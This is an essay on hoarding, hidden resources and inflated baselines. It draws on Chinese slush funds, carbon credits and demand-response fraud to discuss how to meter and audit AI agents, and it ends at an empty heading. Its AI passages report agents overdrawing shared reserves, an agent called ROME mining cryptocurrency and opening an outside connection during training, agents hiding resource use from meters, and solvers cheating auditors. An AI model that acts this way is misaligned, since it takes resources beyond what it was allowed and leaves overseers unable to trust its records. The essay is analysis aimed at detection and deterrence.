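In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a language model a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent's nightly demand exceeded its daytime surplus by 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so together they had to cover 11 kWh per round by drawing on the reserve or cutting their demand. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity service going and warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents could not communicate.

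The table shows how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it renewed fastest. Each figure comes from ten runs of 24 rounds.

| Fastest renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

When energy was plentiful, the agents preserved the reserve. At the slowest renewal rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. Their combined requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the fastest renewal, or about 11 kWh, so they asked for roughly what they needed at the time. They could have saved the reserve by cutting demand somewhat. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested agents would have done this if they had given enough weight to later rounds. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's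 average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

The agents in this experiment drew too much but did not stockpile, because the rules capped each request at the agent's current unmet demand. The study used only one set of instructions, which did not ask the agents to cooperate.

Rules for sharing out a scarce resource can also encourage excessive requests. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents each requested between 2 and 8 units of computing power from a server with 20. If the requests exceeded 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total requests)². Under this rule, each agent gets 4 units if all ask for 4, but only 2 if all ask for 8. If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and they get about 2.8 each. An agent can therefore gain by asking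 for more than its share, as a Soviet factory could.

The agents asked for too much whether their instructions put their own work first, put avoiding the cutback first, or gave no order of priority. The overload was worst when their own work came first. Each run lasted only five rounds, and the agents could not save unused computing power for later rounds.

Agents can also share well. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month double up to that limit. Under the paper's method, the agents consider whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing. Each agent takes 10 tons, which leaves 50 to grow back to 100. This problem is easier than the energy reserve because an equal share of the sustainable catch is easy to calculate and no agent has a fixed demand to meet.

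Software agents can worsen a shortage by reacting to it, as factories did. *HiveMind* (2026) describes agents that reach a service's request limit and keep retrying independently, which can increase the load while the service is already refusing requests. It proposes a central scheduler that decides when each agent may retry and treats slow responses as an early sign of congestion. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that decided separately whether to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting agents learn by reinforcement each increased overload.

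Improving the supply may not be enough if agents still act as though it were scarce. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two simulated servers. When capacity increased, groups did not fully use it, even when they shared evidence of the increase. Agents missed fewer deadlines when they were told that a server could recover.

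Researchers could test directly for hoarding by letting agents store a resource between tasks, varying how reliably it arrives while keeping the average supply the same, and separately varying the charge for idle units. If agents stockpile as a precaution, their stocks should shrink as supply becomes more reliable, even when the charge stays the same.

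## Slush funds, unapproved IT and the ROME agent

Chinese officials have kept some of their offices' income in secret funds called *xiaojinku*, or "small treasuries". This creates a problem similar to the one Soviet planners faced when they did not know how much steel each factory had stored. Such a fund is an off-book resource, meaning money, equipment or access that a unit controls but the official accounts do not show. Households that packed more rubbish into each bag avoided a fee openly, but a secret fund works only while nobody finds it. Similarly, a penalty on an AI agent's recorded resources cannot discourage acquisition that the developers never detect.

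### China's small treasuries

The Communist Party's discipline commission, quoted in Xinhua's *China intensifies crackdown on 'small coffers'* (2009), defined a small treasury as money, securities and other assets that belong in an organization's accounts by law but do not appear there. The rules that one university wrote for a national campaign that year, Shandong University's *山东大学关于开展“小金库”专项治理工作的实施意见* (2009), list seven ways of filling one:

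- charging unauthorized fees, fines or levies
- keeping the income from selling or renting out property
- claiming money for meetings, labor, training or consulting as a pretext
- leaving business income out of the accounts
- recording expenses that never occurred
- claiming money with fake invoices
- moving money between an office and the units above or below it

Several of these methods turn an official budget into private savings. An office with money left in December could pay a friendly hotel for a training course that never took place, and the hotel could hold the money for the office to use later. The false expense also makes the office look as if it needs its whole budget.

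The 2009 campaign was the twelfth since the 1980s, according to The Economic Observer's *China Cracks Down on "Small Gold Mines"* (2009). It began with government offices and public institutions, and Xinhua (2012) reported that it expanded in 2010 to social organizations and state-owned companies. The table combines Xinhua's figures with those in People's Daily's *十七大以来官员因公出国规模大幅下降* (2012), a review of the party's anti-corruption work.

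| National campaign, 2009–2011 | Total |
|---|---|
| Organizations covered | More than 1.1 million |
| Small treasuries found | 60,722 |
| Found by the organizations' own checks | 45,835 (75%) |
| Money involved | 31.6 billion yuan |
| Money put right by November 2011 | 23.5 billion yuan |
| People held responsible | 10,429 |

The average fund held about 520,000 yuan, worth roughly $80,000 at the time. There was one fund for every 18 organizations covered, and one person was held responsible for every six funds.

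Organizations reported most of the funds themselves. Shandong University gave its units 12 days to report and promised to reduce or waive punishment for those that did. It threatened harsher treatment for anyone who destroyed evidence or rushed to spend the money before inspectors arrived. Informants could receive 3% to 5% of the money recovered, up to 100,000 yuan.

Such an amnesty can bring in a lot of money cheaply, but it gives a poor measure of how much remains hidden. The Economic Observer reported doubts about the campaign because the central authorities did not have enough staff for a full audit. It also quoted the National Audit Office's auditor-in-chief, Sun Baohou, who said the number of funds was almost impossible to know but estimated that offices might put 82.7 billion yuan into them every year. The campaign found less than half that amount in three years. Its figures cannot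 show whether the estimate was much too high or most of the money stayed hidden.

The university inspectors' one good check on self-reports was their plan to examine hotels, training centers, guesthouses and publishers that did business with the university's units. An office can falsify its own accounts, but it has less control over the records of the businesses it pays.

### Did the funds come back?

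The government started another national campaign in 2014. Gan's *Campaign to put an end to 'little coffers' launched* reported that inspectors would concentrate on violations since the previous year, so officials evidently believed that offices had kept creating funds after the earlier campaign. Yunnan province ordered a clean-up in 2017. Its later rules, the Yunnan Provincial Department of Finance's *云南省财政厅关于进一步严肃财经纪律建立“小金库”防治长效机制的意见* (2021), list the same seven methods as the university's 2009 rules. The officials may have copied an old list, but they also required every organization to check itself for small treasuries by the end of March each year. In 2025 an anti-corruption bulletin, *清风物语* (2025), still described small treasuries as a stubborn problem.

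Repeated campaigns show that the practice survived, but not whether it became rarer, because they covered different organizations and relied on self-reporting to different degrees.

Some of the misconduct may also have moved to places where auditors look less often. The auditor general's annual report to China's legislature, *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (Hou, 2025), covered 42 central departments and 244 units under them. The lower units accounted for 93% of the 28.1 billion yuan in irregularities of all kinds, and Hou warned that violations were still shifting down to them from the departments. In one case, a department sold land-use rights without approval in 2010, and a subsidiary still held the 30 million yuan in proceeds at the end of 2024. Hou did not call this a small treasury, although it closely resembles one.

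An AI developer could face the same shift after charging one agent for its computing power. If that agent can pass work to other agents whose use nobody counts, it can lower its own recorded use while total use stays the same or rises.

### Money for the Contras

In the United States, White House officials created an off-book fund to get around a limit set by Congress. In October 1984, Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money on military support for the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. National Security Council staff then raised money from foreign governments and private donors, and helped arrange secret sales of missiles to Iran at a markup. The congressional committees that investigated the affair reported in 1987 that the sales made a profit of about $16.1 million, of which about $3.8 million went to the Contras.

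Congress could not have discovered the diversion by checking how agencies spent the money it had given them, because the profits never passed through their budgets. The affair became public in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales and Justice Department lawyers found a memo about the diversion. The strict limit on official money had not removed the demand for money, so the officials got it from another source.

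### Unapproved software and AI tools at work

Employees also use equipment and software their employers have not approved, often called "shadow IT". Unlike an official with a secret bank account, they usually want to get their work done, but the employer's records are incomplete in the same way.

In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of more than $1.1 billion. Between 2018 and 2021, their employees, including supervisors and senior executives, had routinely discussed business by text message on personal phones, and the firms had not kept most of these messages as the law requires. Anyone who checked only the firms' official archives would have seen no sign of the missing messages.

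Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, employees have been able to get an AI assistant by opening a web page. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 57% said they had hidden their use of it or presented its work as their own. These figures rely on people admitting to misconduct, so they could be too low. They also combine minor breaches with serious ones, such as giving confidential files to a public chatbot.

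Staff tend to use unapproved IT for practical reasons. In *Why Do Shadow Systems Exist after an ERP Implementation?*, Behrens and Sedera (2004) studied an Australian university whose staff kept using their own system after the university installed official software. Behrens and Sedera attributed this to the gap between what the official software did and what the staff needed.

Employees also often blame slow approval for their use of unapproved tools. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from interviews, and people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame the delay. A company could test the claim by speeding up approval in randomly chosen departments and checking its network to see whether they use fewer unapproved tools than the other departments.

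The effect of slow approval is easier to predict for an AI agent. Suppose a rollout must finish in an hour, a request for access takes two hours, and an unapproved route takes a minute. Every rollout that waits for permission fails, and some that take the unapproved route succeed. Training then favors the unapproved route, even if the agent has instructions to ask first.

### How large a penalty has to be

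The economist Gary Becker analyzed crime in 1968 as a choice between an expected gain and an expected punishment. In its simplest form, his condition for deterring someone is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If someone gains 10 by hiding a resource and has a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty of 100 creates an expected loss of only 5. The penalty has to exceed 200 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

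| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 20 |
| 20% | More than 50 |
| 5% | More than 200 |
| 1% | More than 1,000 |

The penalty here includes whatever the offender has to give back. Under the laws that the Yunnan provincial department cites, a government office with a small treasury must return the money and pay a fine of between 3,000 and 50,000 yuan. An office with an average fund of 520,000 yuan would therefore lose at most 570,000 if caught, so fines of this size would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 91%. The rules depend much more on punishing individuals, who can be fined themselves, lose their posts or face prosecution.

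Charging an agent for recorded resource use gives it more to gain by hiding use. If developers charge 1 point per unit, an agent that hides 10 units gains 10 points. If they double the charge, it gains 20, and with a 5% chance of detection, the penalty for hiding has to rise from 200 points to 400 to offset the gain.

False alarms limit how large penalties can be. Suppose the developers' detector catches 5% of rollouts that hide something and wrongly flags 1% of those that hide nothing. Hiding then raises the chance of a penalty by only 4 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 250 points to outweigh a 10-point gain from hiding. With a penalty of 250, a rollout that hides nothing loses 2.5 points on average from false alarms. If false alarms are more common on tasks that need unusual tools, training will also teach the agent to avoid those tools.

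### What happens when the auditor also responds to rewards

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given. In practice, someone has to look for violations, and they may lose interest when they find none. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this with two AI agents. A "solver" answers questions, and an "auditor" decides which answers to check. Developers train both with rewards.

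The solver gains something by giving a persuasive wrong answer instead of an honest one. Training favors honesty when:

chance of an audit × (score for an honest answer − score for a caught one) > gain from cheating

This is Becker's condition again. The auditor earns a reward for each cheating answer it catches, pays a cost for every audit, and loses something more when it audits an honest answer. Auditing pays when:

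share of cheating × reward for a catch > cost of an audit + share of honesty × cost of a false alarm

Suppose cheating gains the solver 10 points, but a caught answer scores 200 less than an honest one. The auditor gains 10 points for a catch and loses 1 for each audit and 2 for each false alarm. The solver does better by being honest if the auditor checks more than 5% of answers, but the auditor gains from checking only while more than 25% of answers are dishonest. When the dishonest share falls below 25%, the auditor learns in training to check less often. Once it checks fewer than 5% of answers, the solver gains from cheating again, which gives the auditor a reason to resume checking.

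The balance point, where neither agent gains by changing, has a surprising property:

| Score lost by a caught answer | Auditor's reward for a catch | Answers checked | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 75% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 200 | 40 | 5% | 93% |

At the balance point, doubling the solver's penalty halves the number of checks but leaves honesty unchanged, because the auditor checks less often until cheating is as attractive as before. To get more honest answers there, the developers have to change the auditor's rewards instead. However, training may never settle at the balance point, because the two agents can keep circling around it.

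Agarwal and colleagues want the solver to be honest while the auditor makes few resource-intensive checks. No fixed set of rewards in their model keeps the agents behaving this way, so they adjust the rewards during training. The agents' policies change gradually, so a program that monitors the results can switch to different rewards before cheating becomes common again.

Their model also has a simpler solution, which is to make sure the auditor never loses by checking honest work. Honesty and constant auditing are then stable together if the penalty for cheating is large enough. The researchers consider this undesirable when audits are expensive, but many checks on an agent's use of resources can be automatic comparisons of logs and bills. Developers can run these on every rollout, or on a fixed random share, no matter how rarely they find anything.

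### The experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small language model for programming, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver received a programming problem and could write a program or decline. The auditor could then either let the program pass or write one test designed to make it fail. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had led to the best results. It scored correct programs highest and undetected wrong ones lowest.

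At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong programs. The table shows the share after 80 rounds.

| Training method | Responses that were wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards cut the share of wrong programs by 52% compared with the next best method. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, 56.8% of programs were wrong, compared with 84% under the fixed reward for correctness. But the solver declined to answer much more often on those problems and solved fewer overall. It did worse than the other methods and the original model on the researchers' measure of value.

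Each method had a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference. The main comparison also included only two fixed sets of rewards for the pair, so another fixed set might have done as well as the changing ones.

A larger difference from secret funds is that the researchers tested every program themselves, so the rewards could penalize a wrong program even when the auditor missed it. A developer looking for hidden resources usually has no correct answers to check against, and an acquisition that everyone misses is scored as if it never happened. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rewards for an auditor matter, but it provides little evidence of how well an auditor would find what an agent has hidden.

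### What happened while ROME was in training

ROME is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on servers at Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the agent, describes an incident during this work.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations returned at irregular times in several different training runs.

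The team then compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one case it had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had also used processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Its tasks neither included nor required any of this.

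Afterward the team searched all its logs for unsafe behavior and sorted the cases into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behavior that people could not understand or check. It then created training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a chance to finish a programming job faster by changing protected system files. For each task, it added an example of an agent completing the work safely. The team wanted the agent to choose safe actions by itself, but its account of the incident does not compare how often violations occurred before and after the new training.

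### Why did the agent mine cryptocurrency?

The developers call the behavior an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is a means to some other goal, but they do not say what goal mining would have served. Cryptocurrency would not obviously have helped the agent fix a program, and mining would have slowed its other work if both needed the same processors. The incident is therefore weak evidence that training taught the agent to value resources.

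Several other explanations fit the facts at least as well. Language models learn from text about computers, including descriptions of break-ins and mining, so the agent may have continued a familiar sequence of commands with no further purpose. Reinforcement learning rewards whole rollouts, so it could have made such a sequence more common if the sequence happened to occur in rollouts that succeeded for other reasons. The agent might also have downloaded software that contained a mining program. The logs are evidence against this, since the team reports that the agent took the relevant steps itself, but an agent can start a program without any sign that it has identified everything the program does.

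Three facts would help to separate these explanations: who controlled the account that would have received the money, what the agent wrote in its reasoning just before it acted, and whether the behavior became more frequent as training went on. An account belonging to a stranger would suggest copied commands or malicious software. The team's report includes none of these facts, and it doesn't give the number of rollouts or the amount of computing power.

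### What a charge would have caught

Penalizing ROME for its recorded use of resources could have reduced the mining, depending on what the developers chose to record. The table shows how much of each action each meter would have counted.

| What the developers charge for | Mining | Connection to an outside computer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The few calls that started it | The few calls that opened it |
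| Reserved processor time | Nothing, unless the rollout took longer | Nothing, unless the rollout took longer |
| Actual processor load | Nearly all of it | Almost nothing |
| Outgoing network traffic | A small amount | Whatever passed through it |

Suppose two rollouts both complete a task worth 10 points. Each reserves 4 units of processor time but needs only 2 for the task. The first leaves the remaining 2 idle, and the second uses them for mining. If the charge is 1 point per unit reserved, both rollouts score 6, so training would not favor either. If the charge is 1 point per unit used, the first scores 8 and the second scores 6. Because mining adds nothing to the task score, even a small charge for use would train the agent away from it.

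The outside connection is harder to price. Opening it takes about as much computing power as many harmless commands do, while the possible damage depends on who uses it and for what. A per-unit charge would have to set a separate, very high price for this connection, and developers who can recognize it well enough to do that could forbid and block it instead.

ROME's case also shows why records outside the agent's control matter. The developers had training data on every rollout, but their first warning came from a firewall that a different organization ran for general security. Like the hotel records that Shandong University's inspectors wanted to see, the firewall's records gave the developers something to compare with the internal logs.

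The alerts went to the team and did not affect the agent's score, so they could not discourage the behavior during training. Developers could subtract points for each alert, but training would then reward any way of avoiding alerts, including hiding the traffic better. It would be safer to base the penalty on some records, such as processor load, and keep others out of the score. If the recorded load fell while the electricity bill or the firewall's traffic count stayed high, the developers would know that the agent was still using resources their meter had missed.

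## Carbon credits for HFC-23 and payments for using less electricity

Some schemes pay people for using or emitting less than a baseline, which is harder to check than a hidden fund. An auditor who looks hard enough may find a secret bank account, but nobody can look up what would have happened without the scheme. The usual payment rule is:

payment = rate × (baseline − actual use)

A participant can increase its payment by using less or by raising its baseline. Chemical plants, paper mills and a baseball stadium have all been accused of raising their baselines.

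### A baseline from the last ten days

Suppose an electricity company pays a household 5 for each unit it saves on event days, when power is scarce. The company measures the saving against a baseline, which is the household's average use on the ten previous ordinary days. The household could use 20 extra units on each of those ten days, perhaps by cooling empty rooms. At 1 per unit, this costs 200. The baseline rises by 20 units, so the household earns an extra 100 on each event day just by returning to normal use. It recovers the cost after two event days and profits from the third.

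Smaller increases are also profitable. Using one extra unit on an ordinary day costs 1 and raises the baseline by a tenth of a unit, which adds 0.5 to the payment for each event day that uses this baseline.

| Event days that use the baseline | Real cost of an extra unit on an ordinary day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1.5 |

A household that expects one event day gets its ordinary electricity at half price, so it has less reason to turn anything off. If it expects three, it is paid to waste power.

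### Why destroying HFC-23 was so profitable

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a chemical used in air conditioners and refrigerators. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell those credits to polluters in richer countries. One credit stood for one ton of carbon dioxide. The rules counted a ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it destroyed.

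*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) estimates that the equipment costs about $13.6 million, plus $35,000 a year to run. One Chinese plant in the study expected 8.4 million credits a year, equivalent to about 718 tons of HFC-23. Buying and running the equipment would cost the plant about $0.24 per credit over a seven-year crediting period, ignoring interest. At €10 per credit, the plant would collect €84 million a year. China taxed this revenue at 65%, but the remaining €29 million a year would still cover the price of the equipment in about six months.

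Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford, calculated in 2007 that plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits for their HFC-23 waste as from selling the refrigerant. HFC-23 projects received about a third of all the credits the mechanism issued in its first decade.

### The safeguards and what Schneider found

The mechanism's regulators foresaw some of the danger. According to Munnings and colleagues, the rules that covered most of the plants had three safeguards. Plants needed at least three years of operation in the baseline period, which ended in 2004, so nobody could build a new plant to earn credits. The rules counted a plant's HCFC-22 output only up to its highest annual level in that period. Credits were also calculated using the plant's lowest recorded ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22, or 3% if that was lower.

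The regulators announced the program in 2003 but used data through 2004, which left managers time to raise their baselines. Wara found evidence that some plants increased their HFC-23 in this period. If a plant whose lowest ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant was 2.9% raised its highest annual output from 20,000 tons to 22,000, its limit would rise by 58 tons of HFC-23, or about 679,000 credits, in each of the next seven years. At €10 per credit, one year of extra production would be worth up to €47.5 million over those seven years, and the plant could also sell the extra refrigerant.

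The lowest ratio was harder to inflate than the highest output, because a single year with little waste would keep it low. But a plant's past ratio could still be higher than necessary if its managers had never had a reason to reduce it.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. The amount of HCFC-22 they made also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules, and some plants cut production sharply or stopped once they had reached their yearly limit for credits. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different factories, because the same plants changed their behavior when the payment changed. It suggests that plants produced some of the HFC-23 only to earn credits for destroying it.

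Schneider proposed a strict benchmark that would give credits only for waste above what a well-run plant would probably produce. In a reply to Schneider, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) argued that a better baseline would not be enough because the regulators could not credibly refuse to issue credits.

His argument concerns a plant that is worth running only if it can sell credits. The plant would emit 100 units without destruction equipment and 1 unit with it, while the owner's next best business would emit nothing. The regulators would prefer that the plant not operate, but once it does, it will emit 100 units if they refuse credits and 1 if they grant them, so they grant them. The owner foresees this and runs the plant. The Soviet state had a similar difficulty with half-finished projects.

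Calel's model leaves out the possibility that a regulator can write a rule in advance and stick to it. The ban on new plants stayed in place, and a later version of the rules cut the default ratio from 3% to 1%, close to the strict benchmark Schneider wanted. Buyers could also refuse the credits. New Zealand banned companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits starting in December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

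The bans ended the windfall but also removed the plants' reason for destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would emit the equivalent of about 112 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they left the program. Governments later tried regulation, and China and India reported large cuts. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues checked these reports against air measurements and found that global HFC-23 emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tons in 2018, when the reported cuts should have brought them close to zero. Air samples need no baseline, but they capture emissions from all plants together, so they cannot show how much any one plant should be paid.

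### The Russian plants

Russian plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied plants that made HFC-23 and another waste gas, sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), which is also used in electrical equipment. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported their results in 2015. After the plants could profit from destroying waste gas, they generated unprecedented amounts of it without a matching rise in useful output.

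At a plant in Perm, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 before the credits to 16.9% in 2008–2010. The plant therefore generated about 15 more tons of waste for every 100 tons of product, and each extra ton was worth thousands of credits. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. Such credits sold for more than €20 each in 2008, but for less than €1 by 2015.

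Host countries could choose whether to ask for international supervision. According to Schneider, only 3% of the scheme's credits came from projects that had it. The companies did not respond to requests for comment. The extra waste could have had a technical cause, but it is hard to think of one that would have begun at several plants when crediting did.

### Rules that gave too few credits

A study that counts only excess credits may exaggerate the harm. Munnings and colleagues also looked for real reductions that earned no credit. Suppose a plant's baseline is fixed at 600 tons a year. Without the program, it would have emitted 500 tons in an early year and 700 in a later one. With the program, it destroys all its HFC-23 and gets credit for 600 tons each year. That is 100 tons too many in the first year and 100 too few in the second, so the two errors cancel.

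They examined 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 and concluded that uncredited reductions probably nearly equaled excess credits, since demand for HCFC-22 was growing while the baselines stayed fixed. If so, the credits had little net effect on global emissions, because the plants prevented about one ton of emissions for each ton the credits allowed buyers to emit.

This depends on how much the plants would have emitted without the program. The forecasts behind the study put HFC-23 emissions from all developing countries between 84,000 and 145,000 tons for 2002 to 2013. The low and high forecasts differ only in whether plants would have installed destruction equipment anyway. The study's result also depends on plants continuing to produce, and to destroy their waste, after reaching their credit limit. Schneider found that some plants stopped producing at that point, so they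 made no uncredited reductions.

Even if the totals did balance, the incentive to inflate remained. Similarly, a developer might get the right total by setting an agent's reward low to offset its inflated baseline, but the agent would still gain by inflating.

### How many other credits are real?

The broadest estimate comes from a 2024 review in *Nature Communications* by Benedict Probst and colleagues. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar projects that did not receive credits. The credited projects accounted for nearly a billion tons of claimed reductions, about a fifth of all credits issued until then. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions.

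| Type of project | Share of credits that reflected real reductions |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

HFC-23 projects, the most notorious type, did best because destroying the gas costs money and brings in nothing except credits, so plants had little other reason to do it. By contrast, a company may build a wind farm because it can sell the electricity, and then collect credits for a decision it would have made anyway, without inflating anything. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people most eager to join a scheme are often those who can meet its terms without changing what they do.

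The 16% figure does not apply to every credit on sale today, because researchers tend to study the types of project they suspect, and many of the projects they studied followed rules that have since become stricter. The figure still shows that a baseline can be badly wrong even when nobody manipulates it.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Grid operators often pay large customers to use less electricity when power is scarce, an arrangement called demand response. New England's operator began one such program in 2005. It set each customer's first baseline from five business days of metered use, then updated it with later days, leaving out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back.

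A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, normally generated nearly all its own electricity. After an investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) described what the mill did when it joined the payment program in 2007. Following a plan by an energy consultant, Richard Silkman, the mill turned down its generator during the five days used to set its baseline and bought power from the grid, at an expected extra cost of $120,000. It then ran the generator normally again, which looked to the grid operator like a large cut in demand. The mill expected to recover the extra cost within a week.

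The baseline should have corrected itself as new days entered the average. But on nearly every working day the mill offered to cut its electricity use at the lowest price allowed, so the operator nearly always accepted. Days with accepted offers did not count toward the average, so the baseline did not change for more than six months.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) covers a smaller mill in Lincoln, Maine. On each baseline day, the mill lowered its generator's output by 3 megawatts just before measurement began at 7 a.m. and raised it again just after 6 p.m.

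| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising the baseline | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Payments the mill received | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Civil penalty | $10 million | $5 million |
| Outcome | Paid $3,036,419 in total | Bankrupt and unlikely to pay in full |

Both mills agreed to the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Rumford was in bankruptcy proceedings, so FERC accepted a payment only $200,000 more than the mill had received. A company that expected to pay the full $10 million would lose money on average by copying the plan if its chance of being caught were above 21%. If it expected to pay only what Rumford paid, it would lose money on average only if that chance were above 89%.

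FERC also assessed penalties of $7.5 million against Silkman's firm and $1.25 million against Silkman himself (Troutman Energy Report, 2013). The firm denied breaking any rules and said the program had a design flaw, according to Turkel, a Maine journalist. Silkman and the firm fought the case for years, and in 2019 they lost their argument that FERC had sued too late (Akin Gump, *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case*). In 2020 they agreed to pay $1,475,000 over seven years (Portland Press Herald, *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled*, 2020). Because all these cases were settled, no trial decided whether raising a baseline in this way was fraud.

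The firm's argument about the design had some merit. In February 2008 the grid operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. This let it accept offers less often, so ordinary days counted toward the baseline again. Lincoln's last accepted offer came just before the change. Raising the minimum stopped the payments within days, while the penalties took five to twelve years to settle.

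### Lights on at an empty ballpark

On September 24, 2010, the lights were on at Camden Yards, the Orioles' baseball park in Baltimore, although there was no game that day. PJM, the regional grid operator, had just announced a power emergency that would start in two hours.

The stadium's owner took part in a demand-response program through a contractor called Enerwise. One way the program measured a cut was to compare electricity use during an emergency with use in the two hours before it. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them in 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before such events. They switched on lights and air handlers before a test that August and before three emergencies in 2010.

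The extra load from the lights earned nothing. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers beat their combined target by more than the lights had added. In 2010, PJM noticed the odd pattern before it paid and used another baseline, under which the stadium met its commitment without the extra load. Without admitting or denying a violation, Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty, agreed to spend $500,000 on better meters and controls, and gave back $20,726. The repayment was for a separate matter, in which Enerwise had registered a backup generator that could not run reliably alongside another one.

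PJM had help from witnesses, and the lights were easy to see. It might not have noticed an office building that turned up its air conditioning for two hours.

The stadiums have since joined a demand-response program again. The Baltimore Banner reports that they will face no financial penalty if they fail to cut back, although they may lose their place. In the Midwest, by contrast, FERC approved tougher penalties in October 2026 for customers that do not deliver promised cuts. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources* that two commissioners wanted the parties to watch whether the rules also drive away customers that perform well.

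### Household rebates in Anaheim

In the summer of 2005, the city utility in Anaheim, California, tested a rebate for using less electricity. On event days, 71 households could earn 35 cents for each kilowatt-hour their peak-time use fell below a reference level, which was based on their own use on other days. Another 52 households served as a control group. The economist Frank Wolak found that the rebate group used about 12% less than the control group during peak hours on event days.

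Wolak compared the two groups directly, so this estimate doesn't depend on the reference level, but the rebates did. Wolak pointed out that households had a reason to use more electricity on days that could raise their reference level, and that the utility could end up paying for savings that never happened. The rebate can therefore reduce electricity use and still be a poor way to spend the utility's money.

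Rebates can go to households that made no effort to cut back, even if no household knows how the baseline works. A household might use 100 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and ignore the scheme completely. If its baseline is exactly 100, it gets a rebate on event days when it happens to use less and pays nothing extra when it uses more. At 5 per unit, it collects about 40 per event day on average. Some programs average the highest three of the previous five days, which would raise its baseline to about 111 and increase its rebates.

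California's two big experiments with automatic rebates in 2012 had this problem. Staff at the state's utilities regulator found that more than 90% of the money went to customers who had not been expected to cut their use or had not cut it significantly.

### Payments for light bulbs that people bought anyway

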